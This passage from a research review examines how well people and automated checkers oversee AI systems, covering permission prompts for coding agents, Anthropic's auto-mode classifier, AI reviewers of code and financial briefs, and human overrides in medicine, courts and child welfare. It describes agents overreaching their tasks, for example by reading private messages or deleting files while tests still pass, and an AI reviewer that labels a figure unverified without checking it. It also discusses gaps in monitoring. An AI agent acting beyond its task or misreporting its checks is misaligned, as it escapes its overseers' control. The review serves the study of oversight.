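In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) reports an independently funded experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

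That is far better than 13.6%, and the design helps explain why. The prompts described each action in plain language, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to, but many travellers would welcome the call. Excluding that action, participants blocked about 68% of the actions they should have refused.

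In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action, so seeing fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful.

This is relevant to Anthropic's 89% because a block in auto mode isn't always final. Claude may look for a safer approach or ask the user for permission. If users approve blocked actions as readily as Yan's participants did, some of the dangerous commands the classifier catches will run anyway.

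Surveys give some idea of how developers handle permission prompts in their own work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so they may be more careful where it matters most. But these are self-reports, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding it.

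In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that those who check an agent's code thoroughly also check its actions thoroughly. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance.

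Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving more actions without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. A risk assessor therefore shouldn't assume that people will be more careful because they know about the risks or because a system is dangerous.

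### What developers check instead

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan with the agent beforehand, and reviewing the result afterwards.

They took several shortcuts in that final review:

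- They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's own summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

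Some of these shortcuts, such as relying on tests, are sensible for judging code, since good tests can reveal faults that a tired reader would miss. But they are little use for judging actions, because an agent can delete a file elsewhere on the computer or read a password and still produce code that passes every test. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

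One of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, however, read and approved every line for serious software. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and people may supervise an agent differently when it runs for hours.

There is some evidence that people stop harmful actions when they approve an agent's steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving steps to monitoring the agent, and monitoring is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes a second.

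### When the classifier becomes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, while large organisations had to opt in at first. On 22 October it announced that the same default would apply to most of its Claude apps the following week. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable automated review mode.

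In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

For many users, the classifier replaces very little human review. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off, and in those sessions even an imperfect classifier is a clear gain. The comparison is harder for a team that reads its permission prompts, because the team would need to know how often it catches harmful actions itself.

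People still set the task, approve plans and respond to the tool's prompts. Some also go back to reviewing actions that affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each action when Claude comments on a colleague's code.

Other developers of agent software have kept human approval as the default for riskier steps. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform on which an agent can freely edit files in the user's project, but needs the user's confirmation to change files elsewhere or submit a job. Scientists therefore see fewer prompts, and each concerns something they have a reason to think about. This design is plausible given the evidence above, though choosing prompts sensibly doesn't guarantee that people will answer them well.

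Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, although its own testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. An engineer who is about to change a live system could do much better than a paid tester halfway through somebody else's project, because she knows what the system does, sees only a few such requests and will have to deal with the consequences. Anthropic has not published how often engineers in this position catch dangerous commands, so a company that follows the advice would have to measure this itself.

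## Which changes help reviewers catch more errors?

Reviewers catch more errors when they can compare an output with facts that show whether it is right. Confidence signals and automated checks also look promising, though researchers have tested them mostly on errors they planted themselves. The case is weaker for some familiar remedies, including longer checks and making people decide before they see the AI's answer. A good remedy should raise the share of errors reviewers catch without leading them to override many more correct outputs, but few experiments report both rates.

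### Confidence signals

A confidence signal estimates how likely each output is to be right, so that reviewers can check the doubtful ones more closely. The signal helps only if it tends to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

Qazi and colleagues had already found that physicians followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of AI-literacy training. In their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a score and a coloured light for each recommendation.

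According to the trial's registration, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who had these signals scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is good evidence that the signals helped, but the score averages all six cases, three with sound advice and three with flawed advice. If the signals made no difference on the sound cases, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. If they also encouraged physicians to accept good advice, the gain on the flawed cases was smaller. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so either one could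 account for most of the gain.

Both groups worked in sessions of about 75 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how much time the signals would add in a clinic. A light takes a moment to read, but a red one should lead to a longer check.

### Explanations

An explanation can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer, even though it is meant to help the reviewer follow the AI's reasoning and find the flaw in it. In the antidepressant experiment that the EDPS cites, clinicians did worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

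The format of a model's output seems to affect reviewers' accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats in radiology. Physicians who saw the model's reasoning step by step were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its answer, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. However, an explanation could raise overall accuracy by making people trust right answers more, without helping them catch more errors.

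Other results are less encouraging. In a study reported by DHInsights, primary care doctors and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions. They received AI predictions alone, with a written explanation, or with pictures of similar conditions. The explanations did more harm than good in some situations, and lay people were easily swayed when the AI sounded confident. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

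A more reliable approach is to show the reviewer facts that don't depend on the AI's account of itself. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a permission prompt that included the user's original limits more than halved approvals of unsafe requests, though decisions took about twice as long.

For a drafted reply to a patient, showing the relevant test result beside the sentence that relies on it would help the reviewer more than a paragraph on why the model recommends waiting three weeks. If the model has misread the result, its explanation of the wrong advice will be just as fluent.

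### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two and look again if they differ. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach and two others, which made people wait for the AI's answer or showed it only on request. They called all three cognitive forcing. People using these designs relied on wrong AI answers less than people who simply saw an answer with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

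Later studies show that forming their own answer first only partly protects reviewers from an AI's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first on their own and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had been right on their own kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). The study did not test whether physicians would have done worse if they had seen the model's answer first.

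A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues varied the order, using AI as either a first or a second opinion. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither automatically beat the AI working alone. This supports using AI in either order, but it doesn't show which order helps doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes.

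Deciding first can also use up the time the AI was meant to save. A doctor who has written her own reply to a patient has little use for an AI draft. She could instead make a smaller decision before the draft appears, such as whether the message describes an emergency. This would take seconds and might have helped the physicians who sent a routine reply to a patient with signs of a blood clot, but nobody seems to have tested it.

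### Two experiments on confirmation bias

People who have seen an AI's answer may look for evidence that supports it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on this with people who knew the AI was usually but not always right. In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the results also show what can go wrong even with that precaution.

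The first experiment had 192 online participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. After making a guess, they questioned GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, and could then revise their answer. When the researchers put the same questions directly to the model beforehand, it got three of the four right. Half the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation.

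Participants started at 55% accuracy and finished at 71%. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer.

The model's original answer was wrong on one question per participant, or 192 in total, and participants reached the right answer on 72 of these (37.5%). Their overall accuracy was 71%, so the published figures imply that they also answered about 100 of the 576 questions the model had right incorrectly. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so 37.5% overstates how well participants caught errors.

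The opposing arguments made people more sceptical. After the conversation, participants who had read them raised their odds on the model's answer about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold for those who had not. In an unplanned analysis, participants who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong and not clearly less accurate when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant advantage.

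The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first opinion, read a long answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list did not make people more accurate. Those who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse. Experts who looked at the lists judged that only about 40% of the research questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

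After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This still happened in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen one, and two did very badly. With scores this varied, the group is too small to show that people do better without AI.

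Most participants in these experiments knew little about the subjects and had no record like a patient's notes to consult. They were closer to a generalist checking a specialist's work than to a doctor reviewing a reply about her own patient, so the findings don't apply directly to her. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study with more encouraging results and found that its participants had probably benefited from knowledge the model lacked. That advantage should shrink as models gain more knowledge.

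### Time per case and routing

A hospital could also change the work itself, by setting a minimum time per case or sending only some cases to a person. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory to estimate what more time would buy:

**Share of errors found = 1 − e^(−V/κ)**

If a reviewer needs an average of 2.5 minutes to find an error in an output, she finds about 33% of errors in one minute, 80% in four and 96% in eight. The second four minutes therefore add much less than the first four.

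The same model gives an error rate below which checking costs more than it saves:

**Break-even error rate = κ / (c − R)**

Here c is the minutes lost to a missed error, and R is the minutes it takes to repair one that the reviewer finds. If a missed error wastes ten hours and a repair takes ten minutes, checking saves time overall when more than about 0.42% of outputs are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below that, someone would have to audit about 700 outputs and find no errors.

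The model leaves out false overrides and assumes that the reviewer keeps searching steadily. It also requires a monetary value for each missed error, which is easier to set for an error in a financial report than for one that harms a patient. More time helps only a reviewer who uses it well. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had 20 minutes per question and often became more confident in a wrong answer during that time.

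Routing sends reviewers only the risky or uncertain cases, so they can spend more time on each. Suppose a doctor has 500 minutes to review 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong. If she spends 30 seconds on each and κ is again 2.5 minutes, she finds about 9 errors. Now suppose a signal flags 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones, and she reviews only those. She then has four minutes for each of 125 drafts, 30 of them wrong. She finds about 24 errors, but another 20 are in drafts that nobody reads.

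This result comes from a calculation rather than a trial, and it depends on the quality of the signal. Chohlas-Wood's study of benefit payments also favoured directing reviewers to flagged cases, but it was a simulation. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the actions that a model had referred to them were no better at refusing the bad ones. So far, the evidence that routing saves time is stronger than the evidence that it helps people notice errors. The hospital should also audit some unflagged drafts, because otherwise it would not learn what the signal misses.

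Reviewers may prefer to work selectively. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on mistakes the AI was likely to make. Some also liked picking answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which has no obvious connection to risk. The researchers did not measure how many grading errors each approach caught.

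### Planted errors and rotation

Airport security has long tested screeners with planted threats during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Managers can then measure how often each screener spots the planted weapons. The tests should also make threats seem less rare, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

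If 10 of 1,000 drafted messages are wrong, a hospital would have to add about 42 drafts with planted errors to raise the share of wrong drafts to 5%. That adds about 4% to the doctors' reading, and the software must prevent any planted error from reaching a patient. If the doctors caught 34 of the 42, their catch rate would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 90%. The hospital would need a separate audit to count how many ordinary drafts the doctors made worse.

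Several experiments, including Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, have used planted errors to measure how well people review AI. The case for planting errors regularly to keep reviewers of AI more alert still relies on evidence from other fields. A reviewer's measured catch rate also depends on the kind of error planted. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer caught 89% of figures copied from the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of wrong figure.

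The argument for rotating reviewers also comes from research on other tasks, the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, in which attention faded after about half an hour. Rotation is easy to arrange, and it could help someone who watches a quiet monitoring screen. It would do less for a doctor who misses an error in her first message of the day, and people in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If reviewers are swapped too often, they could also lose their knowledge of the patient or project.

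### AI that helps check AI

An AI checker doesn't get tired, and it can compare every figure in a document with its source. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Results were more mixed in tests on code and documents.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines review agents, which are AI tools that comment on pull requests, in public projects where AI had written the code. Developers merged 45.20% of the 281 pull requests that only agents had commented on, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They abandoned 34.88% of the agent-only group and 21.60% of the human-only group.

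The study takes this as a sign that agents can't replace human reviewers. But people may just be commenting on code they are interested in merging and ignoring the rest. Merging also isn't a measure of quality, because a reviewer who catches a serious fault may rightly block the merge.

A more direct concern is that a developer who has to read many trivial comments may well overlook the one that matters. Chowdhury and colleagues examined the 98 abandoned pull requests that had only agent comments. In 60.2% of them, 30% or less of the comments were about serious matters, such as crashes, security holes or poor design. The count relied partly on keywords, and the study didn't compare these pull requests with ones that developers merged, so it doesn't show that trivial comments caused the abandonment.

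Lijo tested an AI reviewer in a more tightly controlled experiment. One Claude model drafted short briefs containing nine financial figures, and another checked them. Some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time in the companies' official filings. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost.

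When the experiment fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the reviewer chose how many lookups to make, the result depended on how common it believed errors were. In one test where 30% of the drafts were wrong, a reviewer that knew the rate let no errors through. Another reviewer, told the rate was 3%, made no lookups on 29 of 40 drafts, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs. If 12 of the 40 drafts were wrong, as a 30% rate implies, it missed nine of them.

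A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The students in Skitka's study also ignored instructions to verify. The AI result comes from one model whose instructions stated the costs, so it can't show how people would react. It is still a reason to test the effect of the accuracy figure in Qazi and colleagues' trial separately, since knowing a tool's average accuracy could make a doctor too relaxed about a hard case.

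The reviewer changed none of the 20 correct drafts it checked, so it made no false overrides in the small test that could have revealed them. But the drafting model had made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the reviewer had no natural mistakes to catch. Drafting with the weaker model and then reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

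### When the writer and the checker share a blind spot

Planted errors can't show whether the checking model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. If both learned the same outdated guideline, the checker will approve a draft that follows it. Chowdhury and colleagues note that review agents often examine code written by a model from the same provider. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, three models rated ChatGPT's advice. One was GPT-5.1, the model that ChatGPT was running on, but the other two came from different companies.

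In an invented example, 50 drafts are wrong, and a doctor working alone catches half of them, leaving 25. If an AI checker flags 80% of the wrong drafts, and the doctor fixes all 40 of those and half of the other 10, only 5 wrong drafts remain.

Suppose instead that the checker makes the same mistake as the drafting model in half of the wrong drafts. It flags 80% of the other 25, which leaves 30 errors unflagged. The doctor may also read an unflagged draft less carefully, because the missing flag suggests it is correct. If she catches only 20% of those 30 errors, 24 remain, and adding the checker has helped the hospital very little.

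Using a model from a different company might reduce the overlap, but different models can learn from the same sources. Giving the checker access to the facts is a better safeguard. Lijo's reviewer could find a wrong figure even if it would have made the same mistake, because it could check the figure against the company's filing. Ordinary software can do some of this checking, for example by comparing a drafted dose with the limit for the patient's weight.

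### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the changes by how strong the evidence is that they help reviewers catch AI errors.

| Rank | Change | Evidence on wrong outputs | Effect on correct outputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show facts the reviewer can check | Approvals of unsafe requests more than halved in an experiment with 80 people | Slightly more refusals | About twice as long per decision |
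| 2 | Confidence signals | Better overall scores in a randomised trial with 72 physicians | Not separated from wrong outputs | Unknown |
| 3 | AI checker | Large effects on planted errors, little evidence on natural ones | Few false alarms in limited tests | Little human time unless it raises many flags |
| 4 | Arguments for both answers | Better results in one unplanned analysis | No clear loss | Two arguments to read |
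| 5 | Decide first | Less over-reliance in early experiments; later studies don't isolate the effect | Unclear | Up to the full time of doing the task |
| 6 | Explain the AI's reasoning | Mixed, with harm in some studies | May help people accept right answers | Some reading |
| 7 | Routing and minimum times | Mostly models and simulations | Routing leaves unflagged outputs alone | Routing saves time; minimum times add it |
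| 8 | Rotation, and planted errors to keep people alert | Borrowed from other fields | Unknown | Small |

Which change ranks second and which third is debatable. AI checkers have produced much larger effects than confidence signals, but Anthropic sells the checker with the most impressive result, and shared blind spots could remove much of the benefit on real errors. The physicians' trial was smaller and found a modest effect, but it measured what people did with the help they received.

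Planted errors rank last as a way to keep people alert, but a hospital that adopts any of the other changes should still plant some before and after the change to find out whether its own doctors catch more errors.

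## Do human overrides improve decisions, and is review worth requiring if they do not?

Human overrides tend to improve decisions when the reviewer is better at the task than the AI or has relevant information that the AI lacks. When the AI is better, overrides often lower accuracy. Even then, there can be good reasons other than accuracy to require review, such as making sure that someone is accountable for the decision.

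### What an override has to achieve

A reviewer who rejects an output usually has to replace it, and the replacement can be worse. For example, an AI-drafted message might tell a patient to wait three weeks before sending in a sample, when the correct wait is four. If a doctor notices the mistake but changes the wait to two weeks, the patient is worse off than if no one had reviewed the message.

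A hospital can measure the net effect of a reviewer's overrides by comparing the AI's accuracy alone with the accuracy of the AI and reviewer together on the same cases. The overrides improve accuracy as long as her false-override rate stays below the level at which she introduces as many errors as she corrects.

Many studies compare a person working with an AI to a person working alone. This shows whether the AI helps the person, but not whether the person's overrides improve on the AI's own decisions.

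### Person alone, AI alone and both together

The best-known summary of this research is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI than today's language models. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

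People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, people with AI did slightly better than either alone, but that gain could be due to chance.

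The results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the pair outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss had people work with an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. In the first, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 percentage points worse than the AI alone. In the second, they classified pictures of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though their analysis didn't test this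 explanation.

An assessor should check whether reviewers are better than the AI at the task before crediting them with correcting it. But reviewers can reduce risk even if they lower average accuracy. For each dangerous AI draft a doctor stops, she could make several harmless ones worse and still protect patients. Most hospitals would need separate figures for dangerous errors before they could rely on this argument.

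In the diagnosis trial mentioned earlier, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases in late 2023. Access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by an estimated 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone outscored both groups, scoring 16 points more than the physicians without access, though the interval was wide (2 to 30).

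The trial is evidence that giving physicians a chatbot doesn't guarantee that they will benefit much from it. It doesn't show that they overrode good advice, because they never reviewed the answers that scored 92%. Those answers came from a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask. The trial also used written case summaries, so nobody had to question or examine a patient.

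The general pattern has persisted with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which it had included. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the shortfall may not have grown.

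An unusual weakness of the update is that AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded work that had not passed peer review, so probably few of the results concern the latest models.

In the update, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier analysis had only three experiments of this kind and could not establish a benefit. The new result is also exploratory, since those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways, but it raises the possibility that having a person check the AI's whole answer is a poor use of their abilities.

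### Hotline workers who could see past a wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also marks the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, although a worker can decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

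A technical fault made some of the tool's scores wrong, usually by a small amount. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

That difference is fairly small, and more than half of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation. The workers did much better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers went on to offer services in more than half of the understated cases that were investigated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

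De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, and could open the underlying records. They had also been trained to make these decisions without a score. It is unclear whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

In the study, a mistake is only a score that differed from what the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score could still be wrong about a particular child, and the data don't show whether workers noticed such errors. But the data come from real decisions and are good evidence that reviewers with their own source of information can correct some of a tool's errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, likewise concludes that an algorithm can improve decisions even when workers don't follow it automatically.

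*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites contrasting work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

### Judges who override risk scores

American judges often see an algorithm's recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined what happened when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode these recommendations. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The outcome was misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new crime.

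Simply comparing misconduct rates would be unfair, because a strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct however poor her judgment is. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 70 with the lowest risk scores.

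Some of those 70 would be people the judge had detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from the results of other judges, including more lenient ones. They could do so because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

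The best judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. The difference seems to have been in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the best judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

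A court or hospital that wanted to let only its best reviewers override would struggle to identify them from their CVs or override rates. It would have to track how each person's overrides turned out, which is much harder than counting them.

By contrast, another study of judges found evidence against automation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) report a randomised trial in which judges saw a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. Seeing it did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The two studies looked at different decisions and used different methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they don't show whether judges should generally defer.

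*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, is similarly cautious. It finds that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, and that researchers still know little about how different judges respond to them.

### Recruiters who also searched for themselves

The Danish recruitment study discussed earlier shows in more detail where people improved on an AI. Kaya and Bogers measured fairness as the selection rate for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. The algorithm's top suggestions scored 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the suggestions and searched on their own scored 0.81, and those who looked at the suggestions and then searched scored 0.85.

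For that last group, the researchers could separate the effect of reviewing the algorithm's list from that of the search that followed. The algorithm's top suggestions for those vacancies scored 0.71, the candidates recruiters picked from its list scored 0.79, and those they later found in their own searches scored 0.88. Reviewing the list therefore improved it, but only to about the level that recruiters reached without AI, and the rest of the improvement came from their own searches.

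These figures measure parity between men and women, not accuracy. A recruiter could contact men and women at equal rates and still choose unsuitable people. There is little sign of such a trade-off in the available evidence, since candidates on the more equal lists were, if anything, very slightly more likely to respond positively. Because recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, the study can't establish that looking at them made the later searches fairer.

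### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If overrides help in some workplaces and do harm in others, a general rule requiring a person to oversee the AI could do either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) goes further and argues that such rules can make government use of algorithms more dangerous.

Green begins by reviewing 41 laws, proposals and policy documents, which take three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Others let officials use an algorithm as long as a person keeps discretion over the decision. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs other information.

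He then argues that people can't reliably do what any of these approaches requires. A token signature is enough for a decision to no longer count as "solely" automated. People who do have discretion often use it to override good recommendations and follow bad ones. The conditions for meaningful oversight don't solve this, because explanations can increase trust in wrong advice and automation bias persists after training.

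The third step in Green's argument is that the policies make flawed tools seem legitimate. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

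Green makes a similar objection to guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign. Such guidance rewards officials for overriding the algorithm, whether or not they are right to. A hospital could satisfy it by having doctors rewrite good drafts. He argues that if officials distrust a tool enough to want people to overrule it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

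The second step is the most open to dispute. The hotline workers, the best judges and the people classifying birds all improved on an algorithm at least some of the time, and Green cites the Allegheny study as an exception. Much of his evidence also concerns risk scores and older decision aids. But his argument can still work with a weaker premise. As long as nobody knows whether a particular group of reviewers can correct a particular tool, a policy that relies on them to do so may still protect a bad tool from scrutiny.

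### Who takes the blame

Green's last argument is about responsibility. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy". Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough. But the chief and the companies had given them the system, and the chief had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

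Green connects this with the work of Elish, an anthropologist who in 2019 described how operators take the blame for failures in systems they have little control over. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

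A doctor might approve AI-drafted messages between appointments. The vendor lists her as the control in its hazard log, the hospital decides how many messages she gets, and her name is on any message that harms a patient. She may deserve some of the blame if she didn't read it, but disciplining her would leave the workload and the error rate unchanged for the next doctor.

An algorithm can also protect the person who uses it from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that judges risk less criticism for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. A judge can therefore blame the algorithm while the agency that bought it blames the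 judge, and the defendant may find that nobody accepts responsibility.

### Testing the reviewers first

Green wants to move the main burden, in two stages, from the individual reviewer to the institution that adopts the tool. He doesn't propose removing people and letting algorithms decide.

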